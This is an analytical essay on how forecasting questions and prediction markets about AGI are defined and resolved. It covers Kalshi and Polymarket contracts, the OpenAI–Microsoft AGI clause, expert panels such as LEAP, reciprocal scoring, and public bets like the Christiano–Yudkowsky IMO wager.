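Huang's March sentence has nearly the form that Kalshi's rule for its "any company" contract requires, since he runs a listed company and used the verb "achieved". Yet PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) shows the contract still trading on March 28, days after the podcast, with a 62% chance of a yes before 2031. Kalshi may have listed the contract only after Huang spoke, in which case his remark came too early to count. Otherwise, traders must have thought that "we" meant the AI industry or that a podcast remark was not an official announcement. If Brockman had used Huang's sentence at the Astra briefing, a "no" on any of the three contracts would have been very hard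 to defend.

### Prices before the launch

Traders had not expected OpenAI to declare AGI in 2026. In late 2025 The Information found that prices on Polymarket and Kalshi implied a chance of 11% to 15%. In April 2026 Kalshi's price was 15% for an OpenAI announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. On June 3 Polymarket's contract was at 12%.

Press coverage of the launch doesn't include the contracts' prices for the following days, and nobody appears to have reported a dispute over Brockman's words or a settlement of any of the three contracts. Under Polymarket's contract, OpenAI has until December 31 to make a clearer statement.

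If someone did dispute the point, the ruling would greatly affect forecasters' scores. A forecaster who had copied Polymarket's 12% would have a Brier score of 0.014 if the contract resolved no and 0.774 if it resolved yes.

The prices are rough. On March 28, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI stood at 51% for an announcement before April 1, 2028, but at 48% for one before July 1, 2028. Any announcement that meets the April deadline also meets the July one, so the second price should be at least as high as the first. Such inconsistencies usually mean that few people are trading.

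Polymarket's AGI contract had drawn only about $78,000 in trades from 504 traders by June, according to Struct. The same page lists $1.82 million for a market on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists whether scaling will lead all the way to AGI among questions that are worth asking but awkward for markets, some of them because they are hard to resolve. It suggests that exchanges have little reason to offer such questions while sports betting is so profitable.

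### A token vote and an exchange's ruling

If someone did claim that Brockman's words were enough, the two exchanges would handle the claim in very different ways. Polymarket leaves it to the UMA Optimistic Oracle, the system that ruled on whether U.S. forces had "entered" Iran. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. A proposer submits an answer, say "yes", and puts up a bond, typically $750. ClearMarket lists the proposers for this contract as whitelisted, so an ordinary trader cannot take this step.
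2. For about two hours, anyone may challenge the answer by putting up a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands and the contract pays out.
3. A first challenge cancels the proposal, and a proposer has to submit a new one. A second challenge sends the question to a vote.
4. People who hold UMA's digital token and have staked it (locked it up in order to vote) decide over roughly two days. Votes are in proportion to tokens. Voters commit to an answer in secret and reveal it afterwards, so that they can't copy one another.
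5. The side that loses the vote forfeits its bond, and part of it goes to the winning side. Token holders who voted with the minority lose a small part of their stake.

The bond discourages frivolous challenges, but it also discourages small traders from making valid ones. Suppose a trader bought 10,000 "no" shares at 88 cents each. A mistaken "yes" resolution would cost her $8,800, so it makes sense to risk the $750 bond on a challenge. A trader with 500 shares has $440 at stake, less than the bond, so he has to rely on a larger trader to object within two hours.

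Voters can also answer that a proposal has come too early, which makes the procedure lopsided. Nobody can settle the contract as a "no" in September, because OpenAI could still announce AGI at any time up to the deadline. But a proposer can try for a "yes" after Brockman's briefing, lose, and try again after the next interview, so those who bet on "no" have to win every time.

The penalty for voting with the minority is meant to keep voters honest, on the theory that the truth is the easiest answer to agree on. This works for a football score, but when the question is whether a remark like "I think we're there" counts as announcing AGI, a voter who thinks it does is still better off voting no if she expects the others to vote no. The design also doesn't stop large token holders from betting on the contract, so some voters could have a financial stake in the outcome.

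Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, writes its own criteria and decides whether they have been met. As InGame explains, an exchange notifies the commission of a new type of contract and its rules, and may list it if the commission does not object by the planned date. The lack of an objection does not amount to approval. Kalshi's staff then compare any announcement with the rule and the named sources. They can pay out before the deadline because a rule change that Kalshi filed with the commission lets contracts expire early once an event meets the payout criterion.

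Kalshi can also change the terms of a contract after people have bought it. Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* amended several election contracts that it had already certified, effective October 31, 2025. Kalshi could use this power to fix a badly worded AGI rule, at the expense of traders who had relied on the original wording.

Traders who dislike a Kalshi ruling know who made it and can complain to a regulator, whereas no one in particular is responsible for the result of a token vote. But token votes are more open, because anyone can challenge a proposal and follow the voting, while Kalshi's staff deliberate in private. The two procedures could also produce different results. If token holders read Brockman's remarks generously and Kalshi read them strictly, OpenAI would count as having declared AGI in 2026 on one exchange but not on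 the other.

### Trading on a company's own plans

When a market depends on an announcement, an insider may be able to decide the outcome, not just learn it before the public does as in most markets. Whoever edited Brockman's notes for the Astra briefing could have changed the outcome of three contracts by replacing "the AGI era" with "we have achieved AGI".

OpenAI, which is worth more than $852 billion, would hardly arrange a launch around a contract with $78,000 in trades, but the contract could tempt an employee who knew an announcement was coming. At 12 cents a share, $1,200 would buy 10,000 "yes" shares, which would be worth $10,000 after the announcement, although an order that large would have pushed up the price in a market with about $9,000 of liquidity. Knowing that no announcement was planned would be less profitable, because a "no" share bought at 88 cents can gain only 12 cents,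 but many more employees would know it.

Kalshi's contract on any company declaring AGI bans trading by insiders and employees of its sources, as the recession contracts do. The announcing company is a listed source, so the ban would seem to cover all of OpenAI's staff, but it may be hard to enforce. The Information reported in late 2025 that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, when wagers on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Polymarket's traders have often used cryptocurrency wallets that do not carry their names, which makes such bets harder to trace.

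A ban on insider trading also removes the people who know most. Without them, the 12% on Polymarket was outsiders' estimate of what Altman and Brockman would choose to say. An insider who can bring about the announcement does not need to predict it, so the defense economists sometimes give for insider trading, that it makes prices more accurate, is weak here.

### The Microsoft clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft could have lost far more from OpenAI declaring AGI than any trader stood to lose. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The license would not cover anything that counted as AGI.

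OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its nonprofit board had the right to decide when the company had built AGI. The definition was loosely worded, and OpenAI therefore controlled when it would be released from the license. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labor markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

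A 2023 agreement between the two companies replaced the charter's definition of AGI with a profit threshold. According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The reported condition is less mechanical than it looks because it depends on a system's ability to generate the profits, not on profits already earned. Somebody would have had to estimate what the system could earn in the future, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposite incentives in making that estimate.

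The profit test could also have produced either of the usual errors, a spurious resolution or a missed event. A very popular product that falls well short of AGI might earn $100 billion over time and meet the test. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic might leave the AI industry looking like Uber and Lyft, with plenty of revenue but modest profits. In that case, OpenAI could build AGI and never meet the test, because its customers would get most of the benefit.

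In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI would have to offer its API only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

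The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but it could not act if OpenAI delayed, because it could only review a claim that OpenAI had made. That was reasonable in a contract between two companies, since OpenAI would lose money by waiting. The 2030 limit served as a deadline, like the one in a forecasting question, and kept the research rights from depending indefinitely on a verdict that might never come. The companies do not appear to have published the panel's membership or its standard for AGI, so outsiders would have had almost no basis for forecasting its verdict.

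On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. But on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft, both take that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone.

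No panel ruled on whether AGI had been achieved under the agreement, as far as anyone has disclosed. The two companies tried a broad definition, a profit figure and a group of experts before choosing fixed dates and a cap on payments.

### What an early or late declaration was worth

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. It paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and a verified declaration would end those payments. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, it would save $10 billion for each year earlier that the declaration was verified. It would also be free to sell its models through other clouds. Microsoft would lose the payments and its exclusive position, so it gained from each year of delay.

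Two things would have discouraged OpenAI from declaring AGI. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and a contested declaration could have meant years in court with its main supplier. Microsoft also owned a large part of OpenAI, so it would have recovered some of its loss through the value of its shares.

The April 2026 deal gave each side much of what it had wanted from the timing of an AGI declaration. Microsoft's license became nonexclusive but runs through 2032, and its income from OpenAI no longer depends on a decision about whether AGI has been reached. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products. OpenAI got a cap on its payments to Microsoft and permission to sell through any cloud provider. The pressure for a deal probably came more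 from cloud computing than from progress toward AGI. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might challenge that arrangement.

Brockman gave his briefing a little over four months later. If he had said the same things in March, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether OpenAI had just declared AGI, and the panel might have had to meet. By September he could treat the question lightly because nothing in the agreement still depended on the answer.

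The change should have mattered to anyone forecasting an announcement, even though it did not improve any AI system. OpenAI had lost one reason to declare AGI (escaping its payments) and one reason to hold back (the risk of a fight with Microsoft). The prices do not show which mattered more, because the difference between Kalshi's 15% in April and Polymarket's 12% in June is small and both markets were lightly traded.

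OpenAI still had other incentives. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company also has a reason to be careful, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and investors can sue over misleading claims. An executive's opinion is easier to defend than a statement of fact, so "I think we're there" attracts publicity while committing OpenAI to very little.

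Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang benefits whenever customers believe that more computing power leads to AGI. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare it, and TechSpot (2026) said both of his declarations that year sounded like attempts to sell more chips. Nvidia's shares fell after both, by 0.3% after the one in March and by 2% on the first trading day after his September post. Shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company much more exposed to OpenAI, rose 15%, though one analyst said such companies gained because Astra had made OpenAI the leading developer again.

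### Odds of a statement, odds of AGI

Kalshi's titles are easy to misread. They are about when OpenAI, or any company, will "achieve AGI", but under the rules what counts is when the company says it has. A reader who sees 44% beside "Before 2030" will naturally take it for the chance that OpenAI builds AGI this decade. Polymarket's title is clearer because it includes the word "announces".

The two probabilities can differ in either direction. Companies may announce AGI too early, for publicity or to get ahead of a rival, and Kalshi's contract on any company resolves yes if just one does. They may also never announce it. Altman says that people at OpenAI talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" more than about whether they have reached AGI. If OpenAI stops using the term, both contracts on the company will resolve no, whatever it has built.

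Companies also announce products, but their most capable systems may be unreleased. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a famous mathematical problem. The AGI Society notes that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof. If such a model were the first AGI, the announcement date would depend on when OpenAI chose to discuss it.

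Traders seem to expect a company to declare AGI before it arrives. In March 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance that some company would declare AGI before April 2028 at 51%. A few months earlier, according to The Information, Manifold traders thought AGI itself was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Manifold uses play money and attracts different traders, some of whom may have changed their minds by March. Still, an eight-year gap is hard to explain unless many people expect a company to claim AGI well before they would accept the claim themselves.

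For some purposes, the odds that a company will declare AGI are more useful than the odds of AGI itself. Before April 2026, a Microsoft shareholder had good reason to care when OpenAI would declare AGI, whether or not the declaration was true. Those odds are much less useful to a government planning for job losses.

Halperin would look at interest rates instead, because executives can't move them with public statements. If investors expected AI to speed up economic growth, he argues, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Expected growth of 10% a year would put them near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra added little. Halperin also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields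 have on average fallen by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Interest rates respond to many things besides AI and would reflect AGI only if investors expected it to raise growth, so they couldn't settle a bet on whether OpenAI had built it.

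## Named judges and expert panels

Some forecasting projects have outsiders judge whether an AGI milestone has been reached. These judges range from a single philosopher to a panel of more than 300 experts. OpenAI, by contrast, was judging its own product when its president spoke of an AGI era. Outside judges can take into account what a question's writers meant, while a fixed test leaves no room for this. But someone has to choose the judges, keep them interested for years and decide what happens when they leave.

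### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who ran a company called Parallel, launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to resolve questions that published figures could not settle. One of their examples was a forecast, made in 2000, that by 2020 a program could become superhuman at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero would very probably have worked, but nobody had built the Othello program, so on a strict reading the forecast was wrong. The Council could rule on whether an attempt would have succeeded. Metaculus's Atari test could also go unmet because nobody attempts it, and it has no panel to make that ruling.

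The organizers also thought judges could decide whether results are comparable when researchers abandon one benchmark for another, and what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge". Judges could also settle questions about opinion, such as how plausible a named evaluator will find a line of safety research in three years.

The members were AI researchers who volunteered. Their number was unlimited, because the organizers could draw judges at random for each verdict. Parallel's recruitment form asked them to sign a public pledge to answer on a date fixed in advance, then to attend a meeting and vote, but they did not have to give reasons. Questions would arrive in batches, perhaps once a quarter, and each batch would take a member about five to nine hours including overhead, for a "symbolic honorarium". Anyone who wanted a ruling had to submit the exact wording on a form, and Parallel might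 then prepare a briefing for the members. Public requests went into an open database, while private ones stayed inside the organization that made them.

The judges saved time by voting without giving reasons, but a forecaster who lost would learn little about how the Council would interpret the next question. The NBER committee, by contrast, publishes an explanation with each recession date.

The Council does not seem to have lasted. It launched as a trial, and both organizers later moved to other work. When Open Philanthropy commissioned a list of AI forecasting questions some years afterwards, many of the questions relied on the judgment of a "resolution council" that somebody would still have to assemble. For example, the council would estimate how much the Chinese government had spent on training AI models, because the writers expected no reliable official figure. Judges are useful when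 they have later evidence that forecasters lacked. The writers doubted that the council could help with the risk of human extinction from a very large training run, since its members would not necessarily know more than the forecasters did.

### A philosopher and a checklist

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute included two questions about AGI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, one to be resolved by a checklist and the other by a human judge. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part for four months and made the last changes to their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

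The checklist question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level APPS problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. This is roughly Metaculus's strong question with the Atari game in place of the model car. The other question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians:

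| Group | Checklist: even odds by | Checklist: 90% range | Bostrom by 2030 | Bostrom by 2050 | Bostrom by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035–2120 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029–2097 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Domain experts | 2046 | 2029–2100 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

If the chance of Bostrom's agreement rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for the experts. Those dates are 17 and 10 years later than the groups' dates for the checklist. Forecasters may have reasonably guessed that Bostrom, a philosopher, would want more than the checklist's four tests, one of which involves an Atari game.

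The question format could explain the gap just as well, because the checklist question asked for dates and the Bostrom question asked for probabilities. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking for probabilities rather than dates moved the even-odds date for the same milestone 17 years later. The groups were also small and did not fully overlap. Only 12 to 15 experts, five of them domain experts, answered the Bostrom question, while 23 or 24 answered the checklist question.

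A single judge may also die before the question is settled. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the figures for that year make sense only if someone else could answer in his place, or if forecasters treated the question as one about AGI itself.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI under a stricter definition: cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070 and the median expert 25%. Both figures are lower than the chances the same groups gave of Bostrom agreeing by 2050, despite the extra 20 years. The medians were lower still, at 3.8% and 16%, for world output exceeding its previous record by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The comparison with the Bostrom question is loose, because this survey offered no prizes for accuracy and far more people answered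 it, but participants seem to have expected Bostrom to agree well before AI could replace everyone's labor.

### The LEAP panel

The institute's current project, LEAP, uses a large group of judges. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts who complete every survey earn $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accuracy and well-argued explanations.

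LEAP settles questions in three ways. It uses published data or commissioned expert research where it can. If there is no suitable data, panelists estimate the true value on the resolution date. As a last resort, it scores forecasters against one another's answers, though it did not do this in any of the first three surveys.

Even a question in the first category can need judges. One such question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these famous mathematical problems. If people solve one with AI's help, five mathematicians who specialize in the field vote on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Specialists are well placed to judge these qualities, which are hard to measure. But the question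 resolves no unless there are credible reports from the institute that someone has found a solution. Even if mathematicians checked and accepted an AI proof before a deadline, the question would resolve no if the institute had not reported on it by then.

### Forecasting a vote

Another LEAP question is what percentage of panelists will say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress best matches a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that would take up to five days, and in the rapid one, no human freelancer can outperform it. Each scenario also covers novels, music, household robots and self-driving cars.

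Panelists choose the scenario that fits best, so one missing ability does not rule out an answer as it would on Metaculus. If AI outperforms every freelance programmer in 2030 but still cannot repair a sink, each panelist can decide how much that failure matters, and their judgments may differ widely. When the scenarios came out in 2025, some people thought AI had already reached the slow one, while a critic thought it described something close to AGI.

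Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the experts had been asked to predict a share of the panel's votes. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

A vote share and a probability can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it does not, she expects 10% to say so anyway. LEAP scores a single-number answer like this by its squared error, so her best answer is the average:

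(0.20 × 90%) + (0.80 × 10%) = 26%

A forecaster can answer 26% without expecting the vote to come out near 26%. Another forecaster, who is certain that AI will disappoint but that 26% of the panel will be impressed anyway, would give the same answer. Some participants probably answered a simpler question than the one they were asked, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

The institute's researchers asked forecasters to predict the panel's votes because those predictions can be scored in 2030 even if people disagree about which scenario came true. They could also ask for each forecaster's own probability. That answer would not be scored, but it would show readers what the forecaster believed about AI.

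### The Technological Richter Scale

LEAP also includes a question that the institute will never settle. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge* to rank inventions by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger effect than the one below.

| Level | Technology of the ... | Examples |
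|---|---|---|
| 5 | month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | year | The VCR |
| 7 | decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | epoch | The rise of humans |

Panelists divide 100% among the levels according to where they think AI will stand by the end of 2040. Murphy and colleagues call the question "inherently subjective", so they offer no prize for accuracy. In the first survey, they instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations.

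Level 9 comes close to the usual definition of transformative AI. In the summer of 2025, the experts gave a 32% chance to level 9 or above. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the April and May 2026 survey they gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, a total of 35%. Level 8 was still the most likely single level, also at 35%.

The institute also compared the answers of people who took part in both surveys:

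| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Many superforecasters changed their minds about which level was most probable. The most common choice was "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38%, and "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43%.

Individual answers changed much more than the averages. Over nine months, 15% of the participants raised their forecasts by more than a full level and 11% lowered them by as much. Some had presumably learned something about AI, while others may have changed their idea of what makes a technology comparable to electricity, and the averages can't separate the two. The question is a reasonable way to track opinion, but it can never be used to tell whether the superforecasters of 2026 were more accurate than those of 2025.

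### Scoring forecasters against one another

Waiting for an outcome before rewarding forecasters is sometimes pointless, because a prize would be of little use after some of the events they are asked to predict. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a LEAP survey that asked about a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population.

Reciprocal scoring rewards such forecasts immediately. The organizer asks several teams the same question and scores each forecaster on how well she predicts the other teams' answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might encourage honesty. If forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for strangers to converge on without talking.

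Suppose two teams estimate the chance of AGI by 2040, and the second team's median is 30%. Two members of the first team answer 32% and 60%. The organizer squares each gap:

(0.32 − 0.30)² = 0.0004

(0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.09

The first forecaster scores much better, and the scores are available before 2040. Suppose AGI then arrives in 2038. The Brier scores against the real outcome are 0.46 for the first forecaster and 0.16 for the second. The second forecaster was closer to the truth, but reciprocal scoring had already rated her much worse. If she had foreseen the other team's 30%, she would have scored best under that method by entering 30% herself, whatever she believed.

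Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method experimentally in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict events in the normal way, on questions whose outcomes could be checked. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that even modest gains in accuracy, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, would save a massive number of lives in expectation.

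The experiment could check the answers against events, but nobody can do that for the questions that most need the method. The method works if forecasters' errors are scattered, because the median then tends to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. It fails if the forecasters all err in the same direction, as they have on AI. The 2022 tournament included 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all, and that language models scored well above expectations on three benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well over all 38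 questions. A good general record did not protect forecasters from a shared mistake about AI. If the organizers had scored the superforecasters' AI answers against one another, those who shared the underestimate would have looked accurate.

The teams' written arguments help explain how errors spread. Hadshar quotes one team that thought it might be wise to defer to Metaculus, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the inventor Ray Kurzweil unless there were strong arguments to the contrary. Elsewhere the same team cited a survey of researchers and the fact that Metaculus's forecast dates for AGI had moved earlier. If every team consults the same few forecasts, agreement between teams is weaker evidence than it seems.

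In a similar case, the LEAP survey of spring 2026 asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had almost reached the experts' December figure with more than seven months to go. The three medians were within half an hour of each other, so nearly everyone who forecast close to them would have scored well under reciprocal scoring.

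### When the judge disappears

Manifold usually lets the person who creates a market settle it. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* described AGI as the ability to apply intelligence to a wide variety of problems "much like a human being", and required that someone create and publicly announce such a system. When traders asked for more precise criteria, the creator had not found a list that seemed right and planned to stay close to the general consensus. The creator promised to add a list to the description later, but left the site without doing so. The same person had opened about two dozen markets with the same criteria, for deadlines as late as 2048.

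On November 2, 2025, a moderator added a rule that the market would use another Manifold market, on the year AGI arrives, as its baseline. If that market resolves no for 2026 and every earlier year, this one also resolves no. If it resolves yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before they decide.

A yes therefore has to pass two judgements, while a no has to pass only one. A trader who gives the baseline market a 5% chance of a yes, and thinks the moderators would then agree 60% of the time, should pay 3%. The market stood at 3% in 2026, though traders could have reached that price in other ways. When someone asked why an earlier price had dropped, one trader answered that excitement about OpenAI's o3 had faded. Another suggested that people had realized the creator, a hobbyist, had stopped logging in and that moderators would be "predictably more conservative".

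When the moderators took over the vacant role, traders still disagreed about whether AGI must match the average human or the best one, and whether it must act with full autonomy. Three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that trade on the site commented that they were not AGI and that 2027 was too early. Moderators who read the discussion for guidance will be relying on comments from people and programs that may hold positions in the market.

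### Grading a definition before anyone votes

The Manifold traders might have avoided some of this if someone had checked the definition first. Aguilera Briones proposes a way to do that, called DAF-AGI, which grades a definition on five points:

1. Could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require breadth, across a set of domains fixed in advance or on unfamiliar tasks?
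3. Does it specify whether the system must set its own goals?
4. Does it name the standard precisely, such as the median adult or an expert?
5. Will the same rule mean the same thing in later years, with any changes recorded and applied only to future results?

Each criterion is graded low, partial or high, with no total score because an average could hide a fatal weakness. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns most economically valuable work, is graded partial on all five. The popular idea that AI is AGI once it beats humans at cognitive tasks is graded partial on the first criterion and low on the next three. People can also add or remove tasks from its list after seeing the results.

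A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies success, who can check the decision or hear an appeal, and who may change the rule. This discloses any stake the author has in the verdict, though such a stake does not make the definition wrong.

LEAP's AGI question would probably do well on the fourth point, because it compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional of 2025. But a footnote in the institute's announcement describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could easily meet the first standard and not the second, so panelists who vote in 2040 will need to know which one applies.

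The grades measure how well a definition supports a verdict, but definitions have other uses. Aguilera Briones notes that a forecaster might give more weight to measurable trends, and that a rule meant to trigger safety precautions should tolerate some false alarms. No one has yet tested whether independent raters would give the same grades.

### Choosing and keeping the judges

The main argument for a panel is that it can follow a question's intent. But forecasters then have to study the judges as well as AI, and a close vote can depend on who is on the panel.

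People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of the experts LEAP invited but 28% of those who responded to its first survey. Suppose that in some future year 70% of this group and 45% of the other panelists agree that AGI exists. With the group at 28% of the panel, the overall share in favor is

(0.28 × 70%) + (0.72 × 45%) = 52%

and the AGI question resolves yes. With the group at 14%, the share is 48.5% and the question stays open. Murphy and colleagues can correct for the imbalance by giving some answers more weight, and when they did so the overall forecasts hardly changed. But the AGI question refers to more than half of panelists, so forecasters need to know whether the institute will count people or weighted answers.

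The panel will also change over time. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% from the first to the second, then by 4%. *Introducing LEAP* describes the project as a three-year survey, which would end in 2028, two years before the vote on the three scenarios and long before the experts' median date for AGI. The institute has promised to recruit a replacement panel for the 2030 vote if necessary, with 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy specialists. Of the 339 experts in the white paper, only 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. The replacement panel would match the mix that participants saw when they made their forecasts, but not the actual panel. This may not matter much, since experts in different fields have given similar forecasts so far.

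Writing a fixed standard into the question helps with another kind of drift, in which people raise their standards as AI improves. LEAP compares AI with the professionals of 2025, so a panelist in 2045 is supposed to use that baseline rather than professionals who have had 20 years of AI assistance. She will have to remember or look up how good a lawyer was without AI in 2025.

A panel can record AGI late even when its members agree, because the recorded date depends on when someone asks them. If the institute held a vote once a year, a system released the day after a vote would go unrecognized for almost 12 months. A panel that can vote only after a company declares AGI, like the one OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on, might never vote.

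LEAP has a conflict of interest because the same people forecast the vote and cast it. A panelist who predicted AGI in 2050 would look more accurate if the panel were still voting no in 2035. One vote in 339 seldom changes the result, so the temptation is small, but panelists from AI companies may also have employers who care about the answer. LEAP already lets panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. Applying the same rule to the vote would remove some conflicts, but it would also remove the people most likely to have used unreleased models.

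If the official statistics for its question on US employment are unavailable, the institute will consult at least three specialists from outside the panel, which avoids the problem. Outside judges could settle the AGI question too, but they would need an incentive to take part. The Resolution Council offered its volunteers a token payment and soon became inactive, while LEAP would pay its 339 experts a total of about $678,000 a year if all of them completed every survey.

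## Public bets between individuals

Two people who disagree about AI can publish a bet for free, while a panel like LEAP's costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The bet names both people, sets a date and puts money or reputation on the result. But the bettors also write the resolution criteria, and often apply them, even though each wants a particular answer.

### A gold medal by 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagree about whether AI will improve in sudden jumps or fairly smoothly. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction on which their views would differ, but most candidates didn't work. For example, Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double within four years before the world ended if Christiano's view was right, but a bet on that could pay Yudkowsky only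 when the end was near.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a bet, with no money staked, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had given gold a chance of "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

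The two forecasts covered slightly different events. Both men started from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition that required the AI to be open source before the IMO began. Yudkowsky dismissed that requirement as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the IMO. An AI finished in November 2025 that solved the July problems would have met Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

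A Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolved yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky wanted a yes, so in principle he could have settled the market alone. Traders argued about whether a new model's success on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano commented on the market that he would judge only the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky also commented that he expected the two of them to work out how the bet had settled.

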